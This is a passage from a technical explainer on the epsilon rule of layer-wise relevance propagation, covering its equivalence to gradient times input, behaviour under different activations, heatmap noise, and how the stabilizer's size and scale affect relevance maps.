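Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. A ReLU capped at 6, which some networks use, is a counterexample. At a pre-activation of 8 its output is 6, so the ratio of output to pre-activation is 0.75, but its derivative is 0 because the function is flat there. The proof works only if every straight piece of the function lies on a line through the origin. ReLU meets this condition, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

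The denominator must also include the bias. In the network above, leaving it out would make A divide by 5 and B divide by 1. A would then send 2.4 and 1.6 to the two inputs, and B would send −4 and +2, for totals of −1.6 and 3.6. These add up to the score of 2, so relevance is conserved, unlike when the bias is included. However, the result is no longer gradient times input, and the first input's relevance has changed sign.

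LRP equals gradient times input only if every layer uses LRP-0. With a positive ε, a gate that depends on the size of the pre-activation replaces the ReLU derivative, and the two results are only similar. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on compressing neural networks, describes the epsilon rule applied to a whole ReLU network as similar to gradient times input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports the same similarity with ε = 0.1 in every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables.

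Finally, propagation has to start from the score, the value just before the final nonlinearity. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation is 0, so starting from its output would make the top relevance differ from the top pre-activation. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by taking the gradient of the score.

The two 2016 papers draw different conclusions from the same equation. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input. They saw the equivalence as a weakness of LRP, because an inactive ReLU has zero gradient even when its inactivity affects the output. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences containing two particular patterns. In their example, gradient times input missed one of the patterns, as LRP-0 would have, while DeepLIFT found both.

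Kindermans and colleagues take the equivalence to show that the LRP-0 map is a valid decomposition. At any input, a ReLU network computes the same value as a linear model whose weights are the gradient, plus a constant from the biases. The map lists the terms of that model. It therefore describes what the network computed at that input, but a neighbouring input may not give a similar map.

### Other activation functions

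The proof used ReLU only to replace a_j / z_j with a derivative. Ancona and colleagues leave that step out, which gives a result for any activation function f. Their Proposition 1 states that LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input takes the place of each derivative:

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · g(z_j) · c_j, with g(z) = f(z) / z

The paper states the proposition for the epsilon rule, but the proof assumes that the stabilizer is small enough to neglect, so the result is really about ε = 0. The equivalence for ReLU follows as a special case, and the paper credits it to the two earlier ones.

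The ratio g(z) is the slope of the line from the origin to the activation curve at z. If the curve passes through the origin, this slope is also the average derivative between 0 and z. The table compares the derivative with the ratio at three pre-activations.

| Pre-activation | ReLU: derivative, ratio | Tanh: derivative, ratio | Sigmoid: derivative, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.25, −49.75 |
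| 0.01 | 1, 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.25, 50.25 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.05, 0.32 |

For the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the ratio of output to pre-activation and the derivative agree near zero but separate as the neuron saturates, with its output approaching 1. At a pre-activation of 3, the derivative has almost vanished, and the ratio is about 34 times as large. LRP-0 therefore still passes relevance through a saturated tanh neuron, while gradient times input passes almost none. This is arguably an improvement, since the neuron's large output did contribute to the score. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-0 coincides with DeepLIFT in a tanh network without biases if the reference input is all zeros.

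The sigmoid curve doesn't pass through the origin, so near zero the ratio of its output to its pre-activation is very different from its derivative. The ratio is about 50 at a pre-activation of 0.01 and about −50 at −0.01, although the output is almost the same. A tiny change in the input can therefore reverse the sign of all the relevance the neuron passes down. The ratios also multiply along a path, so two such neurons in successive layers can inflate relevance 2,500-fold. This is consistent with the poor maps that Ancona and colleagues obtained with sigmoid networks. They conclude that the epsilon rule counts as a gradient-based method only for certain activation functions.

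### When the division explodes

A small denominator is harmful only if the neuron's relevance doesn't shrink with it. The earlier ReLU neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.99 sent those same amounts to the layer below. A sigmoid neuron with the same contributions has a relevance of about 0.5, so it sends about +150.8 and −150.2. If the pre-activation were even smaller, the ReLU's messages would stay near 3 in size, while the sigmoid's would keep growing.

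Leaving the bias out of the denominator has the same effect even with ReLU. If the ReLU neuron has a bias of +1, its activation and relevance are both 1.01. Dividing by the sum of the contributions alone, 0.01, produces messages of about +303 and −302. With the bias in the denominator, the messages are still +3 and −2.99.

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru attribute poor LRP-0 maps mainly to division by small values. They trained a network with three dense layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It reached 91% accuracy on validation images, but the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest were not very informative. The maps for VGG-16 were also disappointing. Small denominators are a plausible cause under their definition of LRP-0, which omits the bias. If the denominator includes the bias, the map is gradient times input, so small denominators cannot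 be the cause. The maps could still be poor because the gradient is noisy, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

Propagation can also start from a fixed value such as 1 instead of the score. The output neuron's division by its pre-activation then doesn't cancel, so the result is gradient times input divided by the score. In the network with biases, the relevances would be 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 3. A score of 0.01 would make every value a hundred times larger. This scaling isn't visible in a single heatmap because all the pixels share the factor, although a negative score would swap the two colours. The factor matters more when averaging raw relevances over many images, because images with scores near zero would dominate the average. If several upper neurons each start with a relevance of 1, each divides by its own pre-activation, so there is no common factor.

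In a plain ReLU network that starts from the score and keeps the bias in the denominator, these problems cannot occur, because the message from neuron j to neuron i equals z_ij · c_j, the contribution times a derivative, however small z_j becomes. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient times input gives the exact limit of the epsilon rule as ε goes to zero and so removes the numerical problem. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the same point about computing LRP through gradients, and add that an explicit stabilizer may dampen the explanation or introduce noise because its value is somewhat arbitrary.

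Code that carries out the division explicitly still needs a guard against 0/0. A blank image region with zero-valued pixels gives pre-activations of exactly zero wherever a layer has no biases. The order of operations can also cause overflow. Computing 3 / 0.00001 first gives 300,000, which is too large for a 16-bit floating-point number, while dividing the neuron's relevance by its pre-activation first gives c_j, which doesn't overflow. A guard for these cases can be far too small to affect the map, so an ε large enough to visibly change a ReLU network's heatmap is doing something other than preventing numerical errors.

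Some versions of the rule, including the formula in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* and a short code listing by Ancona and colleagues, add ε without multiplying it by the sign of the pre-activation. This is safe for hidden ReLU neurons, because those with negative pre-activations have no relevance. But a tanh neuron with a pre-activation of −0.09 does have relevance, and adding an ε of 0.1 leaves a denominator of 0.01, the kind of small value ε is meant to prevent.

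### Why the maps look noisy

If division does not cause the noise in an LRP-0 map of a deep ReLU network, the noise must come from the gradient or from the multiplication by the input. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at each border between two linear regions, where a neuron switches on or off. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the gradient of a deep network can have many jumps.

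The small network with biases has one of these borders where neuron B switches off. When the first input is 0.01 and the second is 2, B's pre-activation is 0.02, the score is 1.01, and the second input's relevance is 3. If the first input moves to −0.01, B switches off. The score falls only slightly, to 0.97, but the second input's relevance drops from 3 to 2, even though that input stayed the same.

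In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how such jumps accumulate with depth. They computed the gradient of randomly weighted networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

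Balduzzi and colleagues explain this by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and each path adds the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active. With random weights, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are similar only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the neurons in a layer and that two typical inputs both activate a quarter of the layer's neurons. Half the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so the fraction of active paths they share halves with every layer. The correlation is therefore 1/2^L for L layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

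The assumption holds on average for networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's inputs across a batch of examples. Without batch normalization, the share of neurons active for both inputs rises with depth. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, greatly slow the decay. For a 100-layer network with skip connections, batch normalization and suitable scaling, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7. Similarly, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the structure in the gradients quickly disappeared with depth in ordinary networks but was still visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

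People often cite this work to explain noisy heatmaps, but the analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The analysis also concerns how the gradient varies from one input to another, while the noise in a heatmap is variation between neighbouring pixels of one image.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give evidence from a trained network in *SmoothGrad*. They moved an image in small steps towards a slightly noisier copy that looks identical to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. If each pixel's derivative fluctuates like this, the map at any one input will look speckled.

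SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Smilkov and colleagues found that using about 50 copies with moderate noise made the maps visibly more coherent, consistently across a random sample of 200 images. The improvement supports the idea that much of the speckle consists of local fluctuations. However, they judged the maps by eye and call their explanation a conjecture, since averaging might sharpen maps for other reasons.

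The noise might instead accurately reflect what the network does. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists this as one of three hypotheses in the literature. The others are discontinuous gradients and saturation, where an important feature has a small derivative because the score no longer changes much with it. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise reflects real properties of the model or a limitation of the method.

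Kindermans and colleagues give a reason to take the faithful reading seriously. Suppose one pixel contains a signal plus a disturbance, and another contains only the disturbance. A good linear detector subtracts the second pixel from the first. With a signal of 2 and a disturbance of 5, the pixels are 7 and 5, the output is 2, and the relevances are +7 and −5. The second pixel carries no information about the signal, but the model uses it to cancel the disturbance. A network of any depth that cancels many disturbances this way would have many large gradient values in places that look irrelevant.

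Ancona and colleagues provide some evidence to the contrary. They removed random sets of pixels and compared the change in the score with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel's effect was positive or negative. Ancona and colleagues link the high-frequency noise in the maps to this problem. Part of the noise therefore misrepresents the effect of removing pixels, even if it correctly describes the gradient at the original image.

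Multiplying by the input also changes how the noise looks. Smilkov and colleagues note that it tends to make maps sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the image rather than from the network. A pixel with the value zero always gets zero relevance, so if black is coded as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted. Kindermans and colleagues observed the effect on handwritten digits with a network that had one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The LRP-0 maps were very crisp on clean images, partly because the background pixels were zero, but degraded as noise was added to the images. The plain gradient maps had a noisy background even on clean images but stayed fairly stable.

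Only the fluctuations caused by switching neurons give a direct reason to treat small pre-activations differently. In the example above, neuron B was barely active and had a relevance of only −0.02, yet it sent +1 to the second input. Under LRP-0, an active ReLU passes on the full derivative whether its pre-activation is 0.02 or 20. A slight change in the input is most likely to switch off the neurons nearest to zero, so their contribution to the gradient is the least stable. This supports the belief behind the epsilon rule that weakly activated neurons carry more noise. This reasoning does not apply to the disturbance example, where the noise-like relevance can come from a neuron with a large pre-activation.

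## How does the heatmap change as epsilon grows?

When ε is zero, the heatmap of a ReLU network equals gradient times input. A positive ε changes only one term in the chain rule behind that result, and this change causes most of the visible changes in the heatmap.

### A gate in place of the derivative

As in the proof for ε = 0, write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_j = a_j · c_j. Inserting this into the epsilon rule gives:

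c_i = Σ_j w_ij · g(z_j) · c_j

g(z) = z / (z + ε), if z > 0

g(z) = 0, if z ≤ 0

For an active neuron, g is the retention factor. It takes the place of the ReLU derivative, which jumps from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation passes zero. The gate g starts at 0, climbs gradually and never quite reaches 1. Its slope is ε / (z + ε)², which equals 1/ε just above zero. The smaller ε is, the steeper the climb, and in the limit the gate becomes the step again. (The curve still has a corner at zero, where it turns from flat to rising.)

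If the output neuron also has a stabilizer, its retention factor scales every pixel's relevance equally. This doesn't change how the map looks, so the calculations below leave it out.

For a network with one hidden layer, the new map equals gradient times input for a slightly different network, in which the function z − ε · ln(1 + z/ε) replaces ReLU. The gate is the derivative of this function, which starts as a shallow curve, roughly z²/(2ε), and later rises almost as steeply as ReLU. In the earlier example network without biases, making this replacement at ε = 1 lowers the score from 4 to 2.90. Gradient times input then gives the two inputs 1.5 and 2.17, the same relevances that the epsilon rule gave for the original network. With more hidden layers, the two maps are no longer equal, because the epsilon rule uses the gate only in the backward pass and takes its pre-activations from a forward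 pass with ordinary ReLUs.

### Small changes to the input

In the example network with biases, gradient times input jumps when the first input drops below zero and hidden neuron B switches off. The second input stays at 2, but its relevance falls from 3 to 2. The table shows the second input's relevance on both sides of the jump, with the stabilizer applied in the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs.

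| First input | B's pre-activation | ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.95 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 3 | 2.66 | 1.84 |
| −0.001 | −0.002 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| −0.01 | −0.02 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.81 |

At ε = 0, the gap stays at 1 however close the two inputs are. At ε = 0.1, it shrinks to 0.02 across the two middle rows and would reach zero at the border, because B's share falls to zero as the input approaches the point where B switches off.

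The same holds for any network of weighted sums and ReLUs. Pre-activations change continuously with the input, gates change continuously with the pre-activations, and a pixel's relevance is its value times a finite sum of products of weights and gates, so the relevance cannot jump. It can still change very fast. At ε = 0.001, it drops from 2.95 to 2.00 between the first row and the last, nearly as much as without a stabilizer. The gate's slope is at most 1/ε, so changes in a pre-activation that are much smaller than ε hardly affect the gate.

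Max-pooling layers and sigmoids, both common components, break the continuity. If two activations in a max-pooling layer are almost tied, a tiny change in the image can redirect all their relevance to a different place. This happens at every ε, and VGG-16 contains five such layers. For the sigmoid, the ratio that replaces the derivative jumps from −0.5/ε to +0.5/ε at a pre-activation of zero. The stabilizer limits the size of this jump but does not remove it, so with ε = 0.1 the ratio still jumps from −5 to +5.

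### Losses along a path

A path runs from one pixel through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output. Multiplying out the chain rule turns a pixel's relevance into a sum over all such paths:

R_i = x_i · Σ_paths (product of the weights) · (product of the gates)

LRP-0 damps relevance no more along a path through ten barely active neurons than along a path through ten strongly active ones. With a positive ε, each neuron absorbs a fraction of the relevance it receives, a larger one if it is weakly active, and the fractions that remain multiply along the path. The table shows how much of a path's relevance remains at ε = 0.1 if every neuron on the path has the same pre-activation.

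| Pre-activation | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 1 | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The strong path keeps about twice as much relevance as the weak one after a single neuron, and about 840 times as much after ten. Even the strong path keeps only 14% of its relevance after a hundred neurons. An ε that seems to have little effect in one layer can therefore greatly change the heatmap of a deep network.

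A small ε removes a fraction of roughly ε · Σ 1/z of a path's relevance, where the sum runs over the pre-activations z of the path's neurons. The smallest pre-activations contribute most to this sum. With ε = 0.1, a path through nine neurons with pre-activations of 5 and one with 0.1 keeps about 42% of its relevance. It would lose half through the weak neuron alone and about 16% through the other nine together.

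Samek and colleagues call the result a "sparsification effect", although no active path disappears completely, because the gate is above zero for every active neuron. The weak paths become faint, and whether a reader can still see them depends on how the software colours the map.

### Very large values

When ε is much larger than every pre-activation, the gate is close to z/ε. In a network with L hidden layers, each path passes through L gates, so:

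R_i ≈ (1 / ε^L) · x_i · Σ_paths (product of the weights) · (product of the pre-activations)

The factor 1/ε^L drives the relevance of every pixel towards zero. It is the same for all pixels, though, and nothing else in the formula depends on ε. A heatmap scaled to its strongest pixel therefore settles into a fixed pattern, in which each path counts in proportion to the product of its pre-activations. (The exception is a network in which this sum cancels to zero for every pixel.)

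The table shows how the relevances change in the example network without biases. The last column gives both relevances divided by the larger one, the same scaling used in a heatmap.

| ε | First input | Second input | Total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.33, 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.17 | 3.67 | 0.69, 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.58 | 1, 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.228 | 1, 0.85 |
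| 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0024 | 1, 0.85 |

The second input starts out with three times as much relevance as the first. The two are equal at ε = 5, and as ε goes to infinity the ratio approaches 13 to 11 in favour of the first. From ε = 100 to ε = 10,000, the total relevance falls by a factor of about 95, to 0.06% of the score, but the heatmaps at those two values would look almost identical.

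Scaling each heatmap's colours separately completely hides the loss of relevance. On a colour scale shared with the LRP-0 map, the map for ε = 100 would look nearly blank. On its own scale, its strongest pixel is as bright as the strongest pixel in any other map, so a reader may take it for a cleaner explanation of the same score, even though it distributes only 6% of that score. Printing the sum of the relevances next to each heatmap would reveal the loss, although the sum can understate how much relevance is absorbed when positive and negative relevance shrink together.

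The pattern the heatmap approaches as epsilon grows depends heavily on the network's depth. With one hidden layer, a neuron with half the pre-activation of another still has half the other's weight, so the pattern need not be sparse. With ten hidden layers, doubling the pre-activation of every neuron on a path multiplies the path's weight by 1,024.

Small and large values of ε can even rank paths differently, so a heatmap at a huge ε isn't simply a more extreme version of one at a moderate ε. Suppose one path runs through neurons with pre-activations of 10 and 0.1, and another through two neurons at 0.9. At ε = 0.1, the first path keeps 50% of its relevance and the second keeps 81%, because the first contains a weak neuron. At ε = 100, the first path keeps slightly more than the second, because the product of its pre-activations is 1 and the second path's product is 0.81.

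Networks with skip connections behave differently because their paths do not all pass through the same number of gates. A path that bypasses a layer avoids a factor of 1/ε. As ε grows, the paths with the fewest gates dominate, and the limiting map mostly leaves out the bypassed layers.

### Sparse and coarse maps

A larger ε is usually said to leave only a few coarse features in the heatmap. The path formula suggests a possible reason. In an image classifier, the region of the image that affects a neuron, called its receptive field, is only a few pixels in a low layer but a large part of the image in a high layer. The filters and pooling steps in VGG-16 give neurons in the last convolutional layer a receptive field 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. If only a few neurons in such a layer remain strong after damping, all the relevance in the heatmap comes through them, and neighbouring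 pixels receive it from the same neurons.

A row of six pixels, each with a value of 1, can show the effect. One wide neuron adds up all six pixels, so its pre-activation is 6. Three narrow neurons each take a weighted sum of two neighbouring pixels, with weights of 1 and −0.9, so each has a pre-activation of 0.1. The output neuron adds the wide neuron's activation to twice the activation of each narrow one. The relevance of the pixels alternates between two values along the row.

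| ε | First pixel of each pair | Second pixel of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.69 |

The LRP-0 map is a row of strong red and weaker blue dots. At ε = 1 it becomes an almost even red band. The narrow neurons were barely active, so their fine pattern has faded, and the negative relevance has gone with it. The map is coarser but not sparser, because all six pixels are now clearly red.

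If the wide neuron now has a bias of −5.9 and each narrow neuron has a bias of +5, their pre-activations become 0.1 and 5.1. The same neurons are active as before, so the relevances at ε = 0 are still 3 and −0.8. At ε = 1 they are 1.76 and −1.41. This time the stabilizer has removed the even band and kept the dots, and the negative pixels have gone from about a quarter as strong as the positive ones to 80% as strong.

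The two networks have identical LRP-0 maps, but the same ε makes one map coarser and the other finer. A map gets coarser if the neurons with large pre-activations are the ones that respond to broad patterns, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

Increasing ε isn't guaranteed to make the heatmap sparser either. If all the neurons in each layer have the same pre-activation, every path shrinks equally and the heatmap's pattern doesn't change. The stabilizer can also make an irrelevant pixel relevant. Suppose a pixel contributes +2 to the score through a neuron with a pre-activation of 5, and −2 through a neuron with a pre-activation of 1. Under LRP-0 the two contributions cancel and the pixel is white. At ε = 1 they shrink to +1.67 and −1, and the pixel turns red with a relevance of 0.67.

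A heatmap can show fine detail even when its relevance comes from neurons with wide receptive fields. Such a neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, which may differ sharply from one position to the next. If one neuron near the top keeps its relevance as epsilon grows, it can produce a large patch of fine red and blue speckle, unless damping in the lower layers removes the speckle.

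Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, modify LRP to enforce sparsity directly by pruning the propagation. They do this because explanation methods usually leave people to separate relevant features from noise, which is possible with a photograph but not with something as complex as a genome sequence. A hard cut can bring back jumps, however, since a neuron close to the cut-off may be kept for one input and dropped for a nearly identical one. The epsilon rule avoids such jumps because it never sets the contribution of an active neuron to zero.

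### What published heatmaps look like

Evidence that a larger ε gives coarser maps for trained networks first appeared in the paper that introduced the rule. Bach and colleagues used a ready-made image classifier from Caffe, an open-source software package, to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. They explained its output for four photographs from Wikimedia Commons, showing a rooster, a black widow spider, a tabby cat and an espresso cup. For each photograph, the paper includes one map for ε = 0.01, one for ε = 100 and one made with the alpha-beta rule.

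The maps for ε = 0.01 have the finest grain and the most negative relevance of the three. At ε = 100, the maps are less grainy and have less negative relevance. Bach and colleagues observed the same changes when they compared other small and large values of ε. They do not describe the change as sparsity, and the map in the six-pixel example also lost grain and negative relevance without becoming sparser.

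Their explanation assumes that neurons with small pre-activations, which the stabilizer damps most, send a large part of the negative messages. This is reasonable when a small pre-activation results from positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, because one of the two groups must then receive negative relevance. They also expect that, when the score is positive, most neurons with large pre-activations have positive relevance and send mostly positive messages. Damping the neurons with small pre-activations would then remove mainly negative relevance, and the map would look less grainy because less red and blue would appear side by side.

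The second expectation is the weaker of the two. Bach and colleagues base it on the relevances in a layer adding up to the score, but a few large positive values can outweigh many negative ones and make the sum positive. The six-pixel network with biases also has a positive score, and its negative messages come from its strongly activated neurons. Bach and colleagues call their argument qualitative and say that they checked it on a small number of images.

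The alpha-beta maps in the same figure are also mostly positive, but for a reason that doesn't depend on the network. With the settings used there (α = 2 and β = −1), the negative messages from each neuron always add up to half as much as the positive ones. The epsilon rule doesn't fix this ratio, so its maps become more positive only if the negative relevance comes from weak neurons.

Some of the lost negative relevance may be noise. Samek and colleagues argue that the distant reference point causes spurious negative scores in ReLU networks without biases. They also attribute the noise in LRP-0 maps to this reference point.

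In an experiment on handwritten digits, however, some of the negative relevance did mark pixels that counted against the class, at least in the networks tested. Bach and colleagues computed relevance maps for a wrong class and then inverted pixels, starting with those whose relevance was most negative. When they altered images of a 3 using the map for "8", the score for "3" fell sharply, and the network eventually classified the images as an 8. When they altered images of a 4 using the map for "9", the score for "9" rose only moderately, and the images looked like a noisy blob on a stick. For text, where a reader may want to know which words counted against a classification, Arras and colleagues note that the epsilon rule with a small ε works well in convolutional networks and gives both positive and negative relevance.

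The network can also make heatmaps coarser. In their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues compared a ReLU network trained for 1,000,000 steps (99.2% accuracy) with one trained for only 10,000 (about 97%). Both sets of heatmaps used LRP-0, but the positive and negative areas spread over larger regions for the briefly trained network. A difference in coarseness between heatmaps of two networks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ε.

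Another common illustration of the rule is a photograph of a castle with a street lamp, classified by VGG-16. With LRP-0 in every layer, relevance scatters over many small spots without concentrating on the castle. With the epsilon rule in every layer, most of the scatter disappears, leaving so few features on the castle that the map is hard to read. The rule makes this map sparse, whereas it mainly removed grain and negative relevance from the Caffe network's maps.

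The castle is one image, the figure from the Caffe network shows four, and people judged all of them by eye.

The stabilizer does not remove all the noise. *SmoothLRP* (2021) averages LRP maps over many random variations of the input, much as SmoothGrad does for gradients. It compares LRP-0, the epsilon rule and a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers, on a picture of a castle with a lamp. Averaging visibly reduced the noise in all three maps, for example in the area below the castle. With the epsilon rule, only the averaged map marked the whole lampshade as uninformative. The ordinary epsilon map must therefore still have changed noticeably between slightly different versions of the same image. This is compatible with continuity, since a map can change continuously but quickly. Max pooling can also add jumps.

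## How large should epsilon be, and on what scale?

A stabilizer of 1 absorbs a third of a neuron's relevance if the pre-activation is 2, but only about a thousandth if it is 1,000. The effect of a given ε therefore depends on the size of the pre-activations, which is largely arbitrary in a ReLU network.

Suppose we multiply all the weights and biases leading into a ReLU layer by 10. Every pre-activation in the layer is then multiplied by 10, and so is every activation, because ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. If we also divide the layer's outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives the same contributions as before, so the network computes the same output for every input.

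In the earlier example network without biases, rescaling raises the hidden activations from 5 and 1 to 50 and 10. The score remains 4, the hidden relevances remain 5 and −1, and LRP-0 still gives the inputs 1 and 3. With ε = 1 in the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs, however, the input relevances change from 1.5 and 2.17 to 1.12 and 2.87, because the hidden neurons now pass on 98% and 91% of their relevance instead of 83% and 50%. To restore the original input relevances, ε must be 10.

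Many networks contain batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each neuron's pre-activation. Julia-XAI, a set of explanation tools for the Julia language, has a routine for preparing models that fuses these steps into the weights of the preceding layer, according to its *API Reference*. The network's output stays the same, but the stabilizer now acts on different pre-activations, so the same ε has a different effect.

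Multiplying and dividing by 10 fails with the hyperbolic tangent, because a tanh neuron saturates at pre-activations of a few units regardless of the rest of the network. A fixed ε is more meaningful in such a network because we can compare it with the range in which the neuron responds.

### An epsilon relative to the layer

One solution is to express ε as a multiple of the typical pre-activation in the layer. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, a web page with LRP code for a small digit classifier and for VGG-16, measures the typical size by the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared pre-activation:

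ε = k · √(mean of z_j²)

The code uses k = 0.1 in one layer of the digit network and k = 0.25 in a group of middle layers in VGG-16. The other steps that divide by a pre-activation add only 10⁻⁹ to it. The text describes the quantity multiplied by k as a standard deviation, but the code computes the root mean square (RMS), which doesn't subtract the mean. The two can differ considerably. For pre-activations of 5 and 1, the standard deviation is 2 and the RMS is 3.6.

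If a neuron's pre-activation is r times the RMS in magnitude, its retention factor is r / (r + k), and the units cancel.

| Pre-activation | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × RMS | 97% | 92% |
| 1 × RMS | 91% | 80% |
| 0.1 × RMS | 50% | 29% |
| 0.01 × RMS | 9% | 4% |

These percentages are for one layer. The stretch of VGG-16 with k = 0.25 contains six convolutional layers and two pooling layers, each with its own stabilizer. If every neuron on a path through these eight layers has a pre-activation equal to the RMS, the path retains 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its relevance.

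Multiplying a whole layer by 10 also multiplies its RMS by 10, so the relative ε grows by the same factor and the map stays the same. But neurons in a ReLU network can also be rescaled separately. Multiplying only hidden neuron B's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The table gives the relevance of the two inputs for the three versions of the example network, which all compute the same function.

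| Version | Hidden activations | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.25 × RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5, 1 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.17 | 1.49, 2.22 |
| Both neurons × 10 | 50, 10 | 1, 3 | 1.12, 2.87 | 1.49, 2.22 |
| Only B × 10 | 5, 10 | 1, 3 | 0.68, 2.58 | 0.48, 2.27 |

In the last row, the relative ε does no better than the fixed one. The first input's relevance falls to about a third of its original value because B has changed from the weaker of the two neurons to the stronger. This is a problem for the idea that weakly activated neurons carry more noise, since which neurons count as weakly activated here depends on the choice of units. Giving each neuron its own ε, scaled to its typical pre-activation over a sample of inputs, would remove the dependence on units. But it would require a dataset, whereas LRP otherwise needs only the network and one input.

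The RMS can overstate the typical size of active neurons' pre-activations, partly because it includes those of inactive ReLU neurons. If half the neurons in a layer are at −3 and the other half at 1, the RMS is 2.24, and with k = 0.25 the active neurons retain 64% of their relevance, compared with 80% if the RMS covered only active neurons. Outliers have a larger effect. In a layer with 99 neurons at 1 and one at 100, the RMS is about 10, so the 99 ordinary neurons retain only 28%.

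The size of ε also depends on which numbers go into the average. Montavon averages over the whole array of pre-activations, and the digit example processes twelve images at once, so the ε for one digit depends on the other eleven. Suppose a batch contains two images, whose pre-activations have an RMS of 5 and 50. The joint RMS is 35.5, so at k = 0.1 a neuron with a pre-activation of 5 for the first image retains 58% of its relevance, compared with 91% if that image were explained alone. Zennit, an LRP library for PyTorch, offers the same scaling as an option called norm_scale, but averages over every dimension except the first, which normally indexes the images in the batch, so each image has its own ε.

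A relative ε adapts to the image as well as to the network. If one photograph activates a layer only a tenth as strongly as another, its ε is a tenth as large, and both lose the same share of relevance. A fixed ε would absorb a larger share of the relevance from the photograph with weaker activations. That may be desirable if the activations are weak because the image contains few of the features the layer detects, but not if the photograph merely has low contrast.

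Any copy of the VGG-16 code also needs the step that treats the RMS as a constant. The code computes its messages with PyTorch's automatic differentiation, and without that step the derivative would include each activation's effect on ε, which the rule does not include.

### Values in papers and software

Published values of ε run from 10⁻¹⁶ to 100, mostly because authors use the symbol for two purposes. Some use it as a guard against division by zero, which should change nothing else, and others use it as a damping constant, which has to be large enough relative to the pre-activations to affect the result.

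Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a stabilizer of 10⁻¹⁶. They explained networks that take graphs as input, for example to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water. Many of their inputs and weights were zero, partly because they coded categories such as atom type as one-hot vectors. They had found the alpha-beta rule quite unstable with so many zeros.

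In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) explain how they chose ε, which few papers do. For tiny LSTMs that add or subtract two numbers, they needed no stabilizer and set ε to 0. For an LSTM that rates the sentiment of film reviews, they used 0.001 except with LRP-prop, a variant that divides relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies in proportion to their values. For LRP-prop, they tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and chose 0.2, the lowest value that was numerically stable.

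The reason is probably the denominator of LRP-prop, which is the sum of the gate's value and the signal's. The gate lies between 0 and 1 and the signal usually between −1 and 1, so they can nearly cancel. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.499, the gate's share is 500 times the relevance to be divided. An ε of 0.2 reduces this to about 2.5 times. Choosing the lowest stable ε is sensible because it changes the rule as little as possible, but it doesn't show that 0.2 gives a better explanation than 0.3.

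*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used an epsilon of 0.1 for the Lorenz-63 network and called this value relatively large. The paper standardised its data to a mean of zero and a variance of one, which sets the scale of the inputs but not that of the hidden layers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) used 0.01 on the dense layers of a network that detects skin cancer from a photograph and patient data.

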